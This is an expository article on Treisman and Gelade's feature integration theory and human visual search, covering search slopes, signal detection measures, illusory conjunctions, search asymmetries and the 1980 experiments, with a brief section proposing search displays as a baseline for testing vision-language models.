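# Feature integration theory and visual search as a baseline for machine perception

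## What a visual search experiment measures

Visual search is looking for one thing among others, such as a friend in a crowd or a tumour in an X-ray. In laboratory experiments, an observer looks at a display of simple items, usually coloured bars or letters, and reports whether one particular item, the target, is there. The other items are called distractors. The experimenter varies the number of items between displays and records how much longer the observer takes to answer, or how many more mistakes the observer makes, as the number of items increases.

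People find some targets at once, no matter how many distractors surround them, and find others only after what feels like a scan. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed an explanation for this difference that shaped most later research on visual search, including research that contradicts it. Researchers now give the same kinds of displays to neural networks and compare the results with human ones. Interpreting that comparison requires knowing how the human results are measured.

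### A single trial

In their first experiment, Treisman and Gelade used hand-drawn cards and a tachistoscope, a device that shows a card for a precisely timed period. The observer began by looking at a blank white card, with each index finger on a key. The experimenter said "Ready" and pressed a button. A card with a central spot appeared for one second, and the observer looked directly at the spot. Then the search display replaced the spot and a millisecond timer started. The observer pressed the key under the dominant hand if they detected a target and the other key if they did not. The key press stopped the timer, and the time recorded is called the response time. Computer screens have since replaced the cards, but the sequence is much the same.

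Each display held 1, 5, 15 or 30 items, including the target if there was one. This number, called the set size, changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so observers knew what to look for but not how many items they would have to search. Half the displays contained a target, so nobody could do well by always pressing the same key. Treisman and Gelade spread the items over the same area at every set size, because items in larger displays would otherwise have been further from the fixation spot, and vision gets poorer with distance from it. This made the larger displays denser.

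Distance and density can slow search for reasons that have little to do with attention. Wolfe (2023), in *Visual Search*, points out that an item may be too small to make out away from the centre of gaze, or its neighbours may blur into it, which vision scientists call crowding. In either case the observer has to move their eyes. Experimenters who want to study attention therefore use large, well-spaced items, and hope that if extra items still slow the search, this reflects a limit on how much a person can process at once. Kieras and Meyer (2026), however, argue in *Covert-attention shifting superseded* that eye movements and weak vision away from the centre of gaze may explain the standard results without any shifting of attention.

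### Slope and intercept

The standard graph plots mean response time against set size. The points often fall close to a straight line, and two numbers then describe it:

response time = intercept + slope × set size

Suppose an observer takes 500 milliseconds on average to search a display of 5 items and 800 milliseconds to search one of 15. The 10 extra items add 300 milliseconds, so the search slope is 30 milliseconds per item. Extending the line back to zero items gives an intercept of 350 milliseconds. The intercept represents the time taken by everything that doesn't depend on set size, such as registering that a display has appeared and moving a finger.

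The practice of interpreting slope and intercept separately comes from Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s. Sternberg had people memorise a few characters, then showed them one character and asked whether it belonged to the set. Response time rose by about 40 milliseconds for each memorised character. When Sternberg laid visual noise over the test character, people answered more slowly, but each memorised character added about as much time as before. Sternberg concluded that reading the character and comparing it with memory were separate operations. Researchers apply the same reasoning to visual search, attributing the slope to the search itself and the intercept to the rest of the trial.

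Treisman and Gelade's data illustrate why overall speed is not enough. In one task, observers had to find a green T among brown Ts and green Xs. When the green T was the only item on the card, they responded in 422 milliseconds. They took 426 milliseconds for an S and 446 for a blue letter, both of which they could find in large displays with almost no extra time. So the green T was no harder to recognise than the other targets, and finding it became slow only when other items were present.

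A slope also gives a rate of processing, but the rate depends on assumptions about how observers search. Wolfe (2020), in *Visual Search*, describes an experiment in which observers looked for a patch of plastic among patches of stone. When the plastic was present, each additional patch added 35 milliseconds to the response time. Dividing one second by 35 milliseconds gives a rate of about 29 patches per second. But if observers check patches one at a time and stop at the plastic, they check only about half the display on an average trial, so the same slope implies about 14 patches per second. *Information-Limited Parallel Processing in Difficult Heterogeneous Covert Visual Search* notes that mathematical analyses show that a rise in response time with set size does not by itself distinguish one-by-one processing from processing all items together.

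Each point on the graph also averages many response times. Palmer, Horowitz and colleagues, in *What Are the Shapes of Response Time Distributions in Visual Search?*, collected about 500 trials per observer for every combination of set size and target presence so that they could study the whole distribution, not only the mean. The distribution is skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. A higher mean can come from a longer tail or from a shift in all the responses, and the usual graph doesn't show which.

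### Three kinds of search

Palmer and colleagues used three tasks that have become standard examples, and Kieras and Meyer tested their simulations on the same three.

In a feature search, the target differs from all the distractors in one simple property, such as colour. For example, the observer might look for a red vertical bar among green vertical bars. Adding green bars makes almost no difference to the response time. Researchers say that a target pops out when people find it equally well however many distractors there are.

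In a conjunction search, only a combination of properties identifies the target. The observer again looks for a red vertical bar, but now among green vertical bars and red horizontal bars. About half of the distractors are red and the rest are vertical, so neither color nor orientation alone is enough to find the target.

In spatial-configuration search, the target has the same parts as the distractors, arranged differently. The usual example is a 2 among 5s, drawn as on a digital clock. Both digits consist of three horizontal and two vertical strokes, so no single stroke distinguishes the 2. Of the three tasks, this one has the steepest slope and conjunction search the second steepest.

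The target is the same red vertical bar in both the feature search and the conjunction search. Only the distractors differ, which is a good reason to be wary of calling any object easy or hard to find in itself.

### Why trials with and without a target stay apart

A trial with a target ends when the observer finds it, but a trial without one ends when the observer gives up, and people differ in how soon they do that. An observer who checked each item no more than once would go through the whole display on a target-absent trial and about half of it on an average target-present trial, so the slope would be about twice as steep when the target is absent. The slope ratio, which is the target-absent slope divided by the target-present slope, is a rough check on whether observers search this way. For the plastic among stone, the slopes of 81 and 35 milliseconds per item give a ratio of 2.3.

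Pooling target-present and target-absent trials can produce a slope that describes neither. In Treisman and Gelade's feature search, response time rose by about 3 milliseconds per item when a target was present and about 25 when it was absent. Observers detected the target almost regardless of set size, but tended to look the display over before answering "absent". The average slope, 14 milliseconds per item, would wrongly suggest a moderately slow search.

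Observers also make two kinds of error. A miss is answering "absent" when the target is there, and a false alarm is answering "present" when it is not. In the data that Kieras and Meyer analysed, misses became more common as set size grew, while false alarms stayed rare. Misses make response times harder to interpret, because an observer who gives up early on a large display answers faster but misses more targets. In an extreme case, Treisman and Gelade made the colours and shapes in a conjunction search hard to tell apart. They dropped two observers who could not keep their misses in the large displays below 30 per cent, and the remaining observers still missed about a fifth of the targets among 36 items. A slope computed from correct answers alone understates how hard such a search is.

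### Accuracy in brief displays

Alternatively, the experimenter can show the display for only a fraction of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move to a new place, and let the observer answer without time pressure. If the search is difficult, accuracy falls as set size grows. William Estes and Henry Taylor used this method in the 1960s, flashing arrays of letters for 50 milliseconds and asking which of two specified letters each array had contained. A variant fixes the level of accuracy and measures how different the target must be from the distractors for observers to reach it.

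Brief displays remove eye movements and the decision of when to stop looking. They also simplify the theory, because predicting accuracy takes many fewer assumptions than predicting response time (Verghese, 2001, *Visual Search and Attention*). But the experiment no longer resembles ordinary looking, where the scene stays in view.

Accuracy has a complication of its own. Two observers may see equally well and still score differently, because one says "present" on a faint suspicion and the other only when sure. Signal detection theory separates the two influences. It starts from two proportions:

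- the hit rate H, the share of target-present trials on which the observer answers "present";
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of target-absent trials on which the observer answers "present".

The theory assumes that each display produces some amount of evidence for a target. The amount varies from trial to trial around a higher average when a target is there, and the observer answers "present" whenever it exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and the criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Both are in units of standard deviation:

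d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of display apart. The value of c is positive when the observer leans towards answering "absent" and negative when the observer leans towards "present".

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, work through an observer with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. Imagine that the same observer becomes more cautious and raises the cut-off by one standard deviation:

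| Observer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to answer "present" | 0.9332 | 0.3085 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Cautious | 0.6915 | 0.0668 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The hit rate has fallen by 24 percentage points even though the observer sees exactly as well as before. So if misses rise with set size, one cannot tell from the misses alone whether larger displays make targets harder to see or make people more willing to say "absent".

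The formulas hold only if the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread on both kinds of trial. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption. Perfect scores are also a problem because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind, before computing the rates.

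### The same displays for a machine

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. In a common design, the network first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, yields 256 patches that are each 14 pixels wide. One part of the network turns each patch into a list of numbers and combines information across patches. A language model then takes these lists, together with the written question, and produces an answer one short piece of text at a time. An item in a search display may fall inside one patch or straddle several, and the network has to learn during training how to match each colour with the right shape.

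Search displays are useful for testing a machine perception system because the experimenter controls everything in them. New displays are easy to generate, and the experimenter can add distractors without changing the target or the question. Human results provide a baseline for comparison. Extra green bars barely slow people looking for a red bar, but extra 5s markedly slow people looking for a 2. If adding distractors lowers a model's accuracy in the second task but not the first, the model shares at least the outline of the human pattern. If accuracy falls in both, the cause may be something more basic, such as items too small for the model's image patches. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ apply directly to a machine, but response time needs a substitute.

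### The problem before 1980

Visual search was an active field well before Treisman and Gelade. In the early 1960s Ulric Neisser had people scan lists of 50 lines of characters for a target, such as the one line with a Z. People reported seeing the other letters only as a blur, from which the target jumped out. Neisser took this as evidence of a preattentive stage of vision, which works before attention has selected anything, and proposed that a stage of focused attention follows it. By 1972 Howard Egeth and colleagues had shown that adding more Cs to a display barely slowed people's detection of a 4 among them.

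In 1959, meanwhile, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in the cat's visual cortex responded best to lines of a particular orientation. Other physiologists found cells that responded best to particular colours or directions of motion, and evidence that different brain areas mapped different properties. Experiments on people were consistent with these findings. After looking for a while at a grating of one orientation and stripe width, participants became less sensitive to that grating but not to others.

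These findings favoured the associationists, who had held that the mind builds objects out of elementary sensations, over the Gestalt psychologists, who had held that it registers the whole first and analyses it afterwards. But if the brain begins by analysing colour and orientation separately, it must then combine the results. When a red circle appears beside a green square, one set of cells responds to red and green and another to the two shapes, but the same cells would respond to a green circle beside a red square. Assigning each property to the object it belongs to is called binding.

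A cell for every combination of features would solve the problem, but ten colours, ten shapes, ten sizes and ten orientations already make 10,000 combinations, and the brain would need cells for all of them at every place in the visual field. In 1969 Treisman asked how a person looking at letters knows that the H is large and red and the G is small and black, rather than some other mixture. In 1980 she proposed that attention joins the features, one location at a time.

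## How feature integration theory explains the perception of objects

In feature integration theory, people perceive an object in two stages. The visual system first registers simple features, such as red or vertical, across the whole visual field at once and without attention. Attention, which Treisman and Gelade called the "glue," then joins these features into an object.

A person who walks into a room sees chairs and lamps, with no sense of having assembled them from separate features. Treisman and Gelade wrote that people may be aware of only the last step in a long sequence of operations. In a later chapter for general readers, Treisman suggested that the earlier a step comes, the harder it is to notice by introspection. That would make sense, because people need to react to tigers and cars rather than to patches of colour. The evidence for the theory therefore has to come from experiments.

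### Features, maps and object files

Treisman and Gelade define a dimension as the full range of variation that one independent part of the visual system analyses. A feature is a particular value on a dimension, such as red for colour or vertical for orientation. Two dimensions are separable if different parts of the system analyse them, and combining their values then requires attention. If the same part analyses both, the theory treats a combination of their values as one feature.

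The dimensions depend on how people perceive, not on physics. For example, people register how much brighter a surface is than its surroundings rather than its absolute brightness, and they may register something as complex as symmetry directly. The theory therefore does not list the features, which creates a risk of circularity. If experimenters call a property a feature because it pops out, no experiment can refute the claim that features pop out. To avoid this, Treisman and Gelade derived several tests from the theory and asked whether they all identified the same features.

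The 1980 paper describes separable dimensions, how features are registered in parallel and how attention joins them, but it explains much less about how attending to a place gives access to the features there. Treisman and Souther (1985), in *Search Asymmetry*, explained this with a diagram of the whole system. Each feature has a map of the visual field, which is active wherever that feature occurs. Red and green have one map each, and orientations from vertical to horizontal have a stack of maps. Without attention, a person can tell only whether a map is active and roughly how much. The map also contains the feature's positions, but a person needs attention to retrieve them.

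The other addition was a master map of locations, which marks where something stands out from its surroundings but not what is there. Attention selects a place on this map, retrieves the features that the separate maps hold for that place, and joins them. Researchers call the selected region the spotlight or window of attention. The window can be narrowed to one item or widened to include several, whose features may then join in the wrong combinations. Features inside the window do not combine with features outside it.

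The joined features go into an object file, a temporary record of one object. Treisman, Kahneman and Burkell introduced the term in 1983. The person can compare the file with memory to recognise the object, and can update it as the object moves or changes. In the 1980 version of the theory, the joined features passed into memory, where they could separate again. The theory had all of these parts by 1988.

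Treisman and Gelade also described a second way that people perceive objects when they can't attend to everything. In a familiar setting, people can predict which objects are likely and check only that the right features are present somewhere. Even without attention, they are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Treisman and Gelade suggested that the apparent richness of everyday vision may be "largely an informed hallucination". This use of prediction makes the theory harder to refute, because correct perception without attention could always reflect a good guess. Experimenters therefore use arbitrary combinations of colour and shape, which observers can't predict.

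### The same red bar in two searches

Suppose an observer looks for a red vertical bar among 11 green vertical bars. The map for vertical is active in 12 places, the map for green in 11, and the map for red in one. The observer needs only to detect activity in the red map to answer "present", and adding more green bars doesn't change that map. The observer can answer before knowing where the bar is. Attention may then go to the red bar and join its colour and orientation, but the answer doesn't depend on this.

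Now put the same bar among six green vertical bars and five red horizontal ones. The table compares this display with one in which a sixth red horizontal bar replaces the target:

| Feature map | Active places with the target | Active places without it |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 6 | 6 |
| Vertical | 7 | 6 |
| Horizontal | 5 | 6 |

The maps for red, green, vertical and horizontal are all active whether or not the display contains a red vertical bar, and the total activity in each map barely differs. These totals don't show whether any single bar is both red and vertical, so the observer has to move the window of attention over the master map. It retrieves green and vertical at one place and red and horizontal at another, and the search ends when red and vertical come from the same place. If the display disappears too soon, the observer may combine the red of one bar with the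 vertical orientation of another and see a target that wasn't there.

Treisman and Gelade themselves raised the objection that an observer might search more easily by selecting all the red bars at once and then checking whether any of them is vertical. They answered that attention selects places, and cannot select many scattered places while excluding the ones between them. They cited an experiment in which Kahneman and Avishai Henik found that people were much worse at reporting the red letters in a display when red and blue letters alternated in a chessboard pattern than when each colour had its own area. Later evidence that people do use colour to narrow a conjunction search led to the main revision of the theory.

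However, the theory does not require a separate step for every item. If a display has 15 red Os on the left and 15 blue Xs on the right, an observer looking for a blue O can attend to each half as a whole, checking for blue on the left and for an O on the right. Neither half contains features that could combine into a false target, so two steps are enough for 30 items. Treisman (1982) examined such grouping in more detail in *Perceptual Grouping and Attention in Visual Search for Features and for Objects*.

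### Five groups of predictions

Treisman and Gelade thought their hypothesis implausible at first in so extreme a form, and so derived predictions for tasks that had little in common:

| Task | Single features | Conjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Visual search | Extra distractors hardly matter | Response time rises with each extra item |
| Texture segregation (seeing a boundary between two areas) | The boundary is obvious | The boundary does not stand out |
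| Seeing objects without focused attention | Observers can still register the features | Observers may combine features of different objects |
| Identity and location | Observers can identify a target without knowing where it is | Observers have to locate a target to identify it |
| Ignoring unattended items | The features of those items can interfere with the task | The way those features are combined makes no difference |

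The nine experiments in the paper cover search, texture and location. For illusory conjunctions and unattended items, Treisman and Gelade relied mostly on other work, some of which seemed to conflict with their theory. People sometimes respond to the meaning of words they are not attending to, yet a word is surely a conjunction of features, and the theory says that perceiving conjunctions reliably requires attention. Treisman and Gelade noted that these responses occurred on only 5 to 30 per cent of trials, and suggested that one or two features of an expected word might be enough to trigger them.

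### Texture boundaries and misplaced targets

Experiment V tested texture segregation with packs of cards. Each card showed 25 red and blue Os and Vs in a square, divided into two groups by an invisible horizontal or vertical boundary. In the colour pack, red letters were on one side and blue letters on the other. In the shape pack, the boundary separated Os from Vs. In the conjunction pack, red Os and blue Vs were on one side and blue Os and red Vs on the other, so both sides contained the same colours and the same shapes. Eight people sorted the cards into two piles by the direction of the boundary. They also sorted a control pack in which a drawn line marked the boundary. Half of them held the pack face up. The others held it face down and turned over each card, so that they could not study the next card while putting one down.

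Experiment VI tested whether the conjunction pack was hard only because two dimensions mattered at once. Eight new people sorted a pack in which some letters differed across the boundary in colour and others in shape. The table gives the mean times for a pack of 24 cards, in seconds:

| Pack | Experiment V, face up | Experiment V, face down | Experiment VI, face down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn line | 14.5 | 24.6 | 24.2 |
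| Colour | 15.9 | 25.1 | – |
| Shape | 16.2 | 25.6 | – |
| Colour for some letters, shape for others | – | – | 26.9 |
| Conjunction | 24.4 | 35.2 | 32.9 |

In Experiment V, people sorted cards with a colour or shape boundary almost as fast as cards with a drawn line, but cards with a conjunction boundary took about 430 milliseconds longer each than those with a drawn line. Most people sorted the conjunction cards by picking one combination, such as the red Os, finding every example and working out where the boundary had to be. Mixing colour and shape differences slowed sorting only a little, so having two relevant dimensions explains only a small part of the conjunction delay.

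In Experiment VII, participants judged the direction of a boundary between two groups of black letters. They took about 790 milliseconds on average when only one group contained letters with a short diagonal stroke, such as R and Q against P and O. When no single stroke distinguished the groups, they took 978 milliseconds with one set of letters and 1,114 with another. These averages exclude one of the six participants, who was slow with every set and did not benefit from the distinctive stroke. Treisman and Gelade concluded that some people may not use feature information automatically, which is a considerable concession because their theory holds that features are registered automatically.

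Experiments VIII and IX tested how well people could identify and locate a target. Two rows of six letters appeared briefly, followed by a mask of coloured fragments that cut short further processing. The distractors were pink Os and blue Xs. In the feature condition, the target was either an H or an orange letter. In the conjunction condition, it was either a pink X or a blue O. Six people reported which of the two targets they had seen and where. Treisman and Gelade adjusted the exposure so that people named the target correctly about 80 per cent of the time, which required 65 milliseconds for features and 414 for conjunctions.

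The important trials in Experiment VIII were those on which people put the target in entirely the wrong place. On these trials they named feature targets correctly 68 per cent of the time and conjunction targets 50 per cent, which is chance with two possible targets. Experiment IX repeated the comparison with equal exposures, averaging 117 milliseconds, in case the longer exposure had changed how people did the conjunction task. People named 75 per cent of feature targets correctly and 45 per cent of conjunction targets. When people in Experiment VIII were only one position out, they did better than chance even with conjunctions. Treisman and Gelade suggested that the window of attention had sometimes covered two neighbouring letters.

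This is fairly direct evidence that a person can know that something orange was present without knowing where it was. A weakness is that, with only two possible targets, an observer who is confident they saw no orange can infer that the target was an H without seeing one, and would then have to guess its position. Treisman and Gelade said that the idea that features lack accessible locations goes further than their theory requires.

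### Illusory conjunctions

The most unusual of the five predictions is that people will combine features from different objects and see objects that are not there. Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, give the example of someone who looks at a red rose with green leaves in a gray vase and sees a green rose. Such errors should occur when there are several objects and the person has no time to attend to each one or has to attend to something else.

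*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of Treisman and Schmidt's experiments. Four shapes, each a different colour, appeared in two rows with a black digit on either side. The shapes were circles or triangles, large or small, and filled or hollow. The display lasted about 200 milliseconds, and then a marker showed where one of the shapes had been. Participants were told to prioritise the digits, so they reported those first and then described the marked shape. The digits were meant to make participants spread their attention across the whole display instead of focusing on any one shape.

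Treisman and Schmidt distinguished two types of error. In a conjunction error, the participant reported a feature of one of the other shapes. In a feature error, the participant reported a feature that was nowhere in the display. A single conjunction error is weak evidence, because a participant who missed the colour might guess and happen to name one from elsewhere in the display. But guessing produces both types of error, so an excess of conjunction errors suggests that participants attributed features of one object to another. Treisman and Schmidt found a significant excess in several experiments, but none when participants did not have to report digits.

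Henderson and McClelland used a more exact version of this control in their own experiments, which had four possible colours and two coloured letters per display. A participant who guesses the target's colour will be right a quarter of the time, name the other letter's colour a quarter of the time, and name an absent colour half the time. So if a participant names an absent colour on 10 per cent of trials, guessing should produce the other letter's colour on about 5 per cent, and only further errors of that second kind count as illusory conjunctions.

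In another experiment from the early 1980s, people wrongly reported the target on 35 per cent of trials when the features in a display could recombine into it, and on 22 per cent when they could not. Errors in the second, control condition have nothing to do with recombination, so the size of the effect is roughly the difference between the two rates, 13 percentage points.

Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, pointed out that the conditions with and without digits differed in more than attention. They also differed in exposure, in whether participants knew in advance which position mattered, and in how soon participants could report the shape. Any of these differences could have reduced the errors when there were no digits to report. For instance, reporting the digits first gives people time to forget which colour went with which shape.

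Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, made a more basic objection. Suppose the display contains a red T and a green O, and a participant asked to report the T reports a green T. According to feature integration theory, the participant registered the T and the green correctly but joined them wrongly. According to Donk, the participant may have mistaken the O for a T and reported its colour correctly. The participant would then have misjudged only the shape, with no failure of binding. The usual guessing control can't detect this, because the reported colour is always one that was in the display.

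Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, accepted that people sometimes confuse the target with another item, but denied that this explains all illusory conjunctions. Donk published a further reply the same year. Making the letters less alike should eliminate the errors if people are mistaking one letter for another, but not if they are combining features from different objects.

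Henderson and McClelland argue that the literature has mixed up two phenomena. Most reported illusory conjunctions involve items close together and may result from crowding. William Prinzmetal and colleagues found in 1995 that such errors persisted with long exposures and no competing task, which is hard to explain by a shortage of attention. A smaller number of studies, including Treisman and Schmidt's, found that features were exchanged between items too far apart to crowd each other, and only these exchanges are good evidence for the theory.

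One of these studies, published by Asher Cohen and Richard Ivry in 1989, seemed to support the theory. Participants reported two digits, whose positions they knew in advance, and then a coloured target letter. They most often gave the target the colour of a second letter when both letters lay between the digits, inside the presumed window of attention. Henderson and McClelland repeated the experiment with 18 participants and found a similar pattern, but a closer analysis changed the interpretation. Errors were common when the target lay just inside the position of a digit, on the side nearer the centre of gaze. The position of the second letter made almost no difference.

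This is a problem for the theory, which requires both letters to be inside the window for their features to mix. Henderson and McClelland propose instead that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of gaze. People process a letter in the shadow less well, and colours from elsewhere in the display can enter what they perceive. In another of their experiments, reporting the letter before the digits reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so forgetting does not explain all of them. People seem to attach colours to the wrong objects, but the evidence that this happens because several objects share one window of attention is much weaker than it was in 1982.

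### Search asymmetries

If people can detect activity in a feature map without knowing where it is, finding something that has a feature should be easier than finding something that lacks it. Treisman and Souther tested this with circles, some of which had a short vertical line through the bottom. In one condition, participants looked for a circle with a line among plain circles, and in the other, they looked for a plain circle among circles with lines.

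| Target | Slope with target present (ms per item) | Slope with target absent (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Circle with a line | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Plain circle | 19.7 | 38.9 |

The theory attributes this difference to activity in the feature map for lines. When the target has the line, it is the only source of activity in that map, so any activity there shows that the target is present. When the target is the plain circle, every distractor produces activity in the map, and the observer has to find the one circle that produces none. The observer must therefore check whether each circle has a line, which is the same kind of problem as a conjunction search. The slope ratio of 2.0 is what serial self-terminating search would produce. The slopes understate the difficulty, because participants missed 13.9 per cent of the plain circles in the largest displays, which had 12 items.

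Treisman and Souther used colour to test whether people are just bad at looking for something described in negative terms. Participants looked either for a green item among red and black ones or for an item that was not green among green ones. In both searches, search time barely increased with the number of items. An item that isn't green has to be some other colour, and that colour has its own map. A circle without a line, by contrast, appears to have no feature that a circle with a line lacks.

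In the same study, Treisman and Souther mixed triangles with the circles. This had no effect on the search for a shape with a line, but it slowed the search for a shape without one from 34.0 to 57.8 milliseconds per item when the target was absent. The first result counts against the idea that pop-out depends on identical distractors. If the observer only has to check one map for activity, the distractors' other properties should make no difference.

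Treisman and Souther hoped to use search asymmetries to discover which properties the visual system treats as features. A circle with a gap popped out among closed circles, while a closed circle among circles with small gaps required a slow search. They inferred that the free ends of a line are a feature and that being connected is not. But the feature behind a given asymmetry was hard to identify. A circle with a line still popped out among plain circles when they added separate vertical lines to the display, so people could not have been detecting the line alone. They suggested that the feature might be the intersection of the line and the circle, or the angles formed there.

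Treisman and Stephen Gormican extended the method to 12 dimensions in 1988. People easily found long lines among short ones, curved lines among straight ones, lines misaligned with their surrounding frame among aligned ones, ellipses among circles, and off-shade colours among standard ones. The reverse searches were slow. Treisman and Gormican proposed that the visual system treats values such as straightness as defaults and codes others, such as curvature, as departures from them. However, none of the line arrangements they tested, including intersection, allowed preattentive detection, so it is uncertain which feature people detected in the original circle experiment.

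These results also changed the theory. A short line and a long line both have length, so the target can't be the only source of activity in a map. Treisman and Souther had already suggested a solution. Suppose a target produces 5 units of activity in a map and each distractor produces 1. With one item, the activity is 5 units if it is the target and 1 if it is not. With 12 items, the activity is 16 units if the target is present and 12 if it is absent. The difference is still 4 units, but the ratio falls from 5 to 1.33, and people generally judge differences in proportion to the total. To see the difference in a large display, an observer has to narrow attention to a smaller group of items, and harder discriminations require smaller groups.

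On this account, search slopes can vary continuously from flat to steep. The account explains more results than the 1980 version does, but a steep slope no longer implies that the observer is binding features, because attention may be needed only to cut out background activity.

Ruth Rosenholtz objected in 2001 that some asymmetries come from the displays rather than the visual system. Exchanging the target and distractors doesn't always produce an equivalent display. In a colour search, for example, the background stays the same, and its colour may be closer to that of one item than the other. In a motion search, the distractors are all alike when a moving dot appears among stationary ones, but they differ from one another when a stationary dot appears among dots moving in many directions. A mechanism that only measures how much an item differs from its surroundings could therefore produce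 an asymmetry, even if it processed both properties in the same way. Before inferring a feature from an asymmetry, an experimenter has to show that the two displays are equally difficult in every other respect.

### Patient R.M.

Healthy people make binding errors mostly when a display is brief or their attention is divided. In 1995, Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman reported on a patient, R.M., who made them even when he could look freely. Strokes had damaged the parietal and occipital lobes on both sides of his brain. The parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, help people to represent where things are. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, R.M. could read single letters and name single colours, but when shown two letters of different colours, he could not see both at once and often saw a letter in the wrong colour.

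The theory predicts this combination of abilities. If R.M.'s feature maps are intact, he should know which colours and shapes are present. If he has lost the master map, attention cannot reliably select a place and retrieve the features there. He should then also be poor at judging location, and according to the review *A world unglued*, he was greatly impaired at reporting where items were on a screen. He also did poorly when asked to read a coloured word while ignoring a white one, which requires knowing which word the colour belongs to. In a later experiment with two moving letters, he often reported the shape of one with the motion of the other.

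R.M.'s errors did not depend on a brief flash or on reporting digits first, so his case answers some of the objections to Treisman and Schmidt's experiments. It is less clear which part of the system had failed. *A world unglued* treats the inability to see more than one object at a time as a limit on the area attention can cover, and such a limit might produce binding errors even if a map of locations survived.

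## The serial scan and the search times it predicts

If attention can join features at only one place at a time, a conjunction search should take longer the more places attention has to visit. Response time should then rise linearly with set size, and twice as steeply when the target is absent as when it is present. Treisman and Gelade tested this prediction in the first experiment of their 1980 paper and used the next three to rule out other explanations.

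### Deriving the 2:1 ratio

In serial self-terminating search, an observer checks *N* items one at a time, in an order unrelated to the target's location, and stops on finding the target. The observer never checks an item twice and always recognises the target. Suppose each check takes *s* milliseconds and everything else in the trial takes *a* milliseconds.

When the target is absent, the observer has to check all N items. When it is present, it is equally likely to be the first item checked, the second, or any later one, so the average number of checks is

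(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

The mean response times (RT) are therefore

RT(absent) = a + sN

RT(present) = a + s(N + 1) / 2

Each extra item adds s milliseconds to the search time when the target is absent and s/2 when it is present, so the ratio of the target-absent slope to the target-present slope is 2 for any values of s and a.

With s = 60 and a = 400, a display of 30 items should take 400 + 60 × 30 = 2,200 milliseconds to search when the target is absent and 400 + 60 × 15.5 = 1,330 when it is present. The straight lines that Treisman and Gelade fitted to their conjunction data give about 2,410 and 1,259 milliseconds. The model is roughly right, but observers were slower than predicted when the target was absent and a little faster when it was present.

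The ratio depends on the observer keeping track of which items they have checked. An observer who picked items at random, with no record of earlier picks, would need N checks on average to find the target and would never know when to answer "absent".

The model also predicts that response times will vary more when the target is present, unless the checks themselves vary a great deal in duration. A target-present trial can take any number of checks from 1 to N, while a target-absent trial always takes N. With 30 items, the standard deviation on target-present trials is nearly 9 checks, or about 520 milliseconds.

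Researchers still use the 2:1 prediction. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention*, for instance, describes a model search in which nothing guides attention to likely targets and the target-absent slope is about twice the target-present slope.

### Experiment I

Six people aged 24 to 29 searched among brown Ts and green Xs. In the conjunction condition they looked for a green T, and in the feature condition they looked for either a blue letter or an S. Having two possible targets in the feature condition made them attend to both colour and shape, as they had to in the conjunction condition. Using the same distractors in both conditions dealt with a weakness of an earlier experiment, in which the conjunction displays had been more varied. Each person did three blocks of 128 trials in each condition, and Treisman and Gelade treated the first block as practice.

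In the conjunction condition, the slopes were 28.7 milliseconds per item when the target was present and 67.1 when it was absent, a ratio of 2.3. A straight line accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation with set size. In the feature condition, the slopes were 3.1 and 25.1, a ratio of 8. Response times in the conjunction condition also became more variable as set size increased, and this increase was steeper when the target was present, as the model predicts.

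Observers missed 8.2 per cent of the conjunction targets in 30-item displays, compared with 3.8 per cent in smaller displays. This may have raised the slope ratio a little. If observers tended to miss the targets they would have found last, the average left out the slowest target-present trials.

The model fits less well when there is only one item. Both equations then give a + s, so "present" and "absent" should take equally long, but observers took about 50 milliseconds longer to answer "absent". They gave that answer with their weaker hand, which may explain part of the gap. Such a constant delay would change the intercept but not the slope.

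Treisman and Gelade also wondered whether practice would create a single detector for green Ts, which would let people find them in parallel. Two of the six participants continued for 13 blocks, or 1,664 conjunction trials. When the target was present, their slopes became shallower over the first seven blocks and then changed little. The lines stayed straight throughout, with no sign of a switch to parallel search. Treisman and Gelade concluded that people may be unable to turn a combination of colour and shape into one feature, though they allowed that longer practice or different training might make it possible. Two people are not much evidence for an inability. Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had also already reported in 1977 that people could learn to search for certain letters in parallel if targets and distractors never exchanged roles.

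### Difficulty, similarity and familiar letters

Experiment II tested whether conjunction search looks serial only because it is hard, by varying how easily observers could tell the items apart. Six people searched for a red O among green Os and red Ns, which are easy to distinguish, and for a green T among green Xs and blue Ts, drawn in very similar inks. If people check items one at a time, harder decisions should lengthen each check. Search time should then rise more steeply with the number of items, but the increase should remain linear, and the ratio of target-absent to target-present slopes should stay near 2.

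The easy search had slopes of 20.5 milliseconds per item with the target present and 39.5 with it absent. The difficult search had slopes of 55.1 and 92.4. All four lines were almost perfectly straight. Since even the easy search had the serial pattern, overload can't be the cause. The letters were in regular rows and columns, so the haphazard layout of Experiment I wasn't the cause either.

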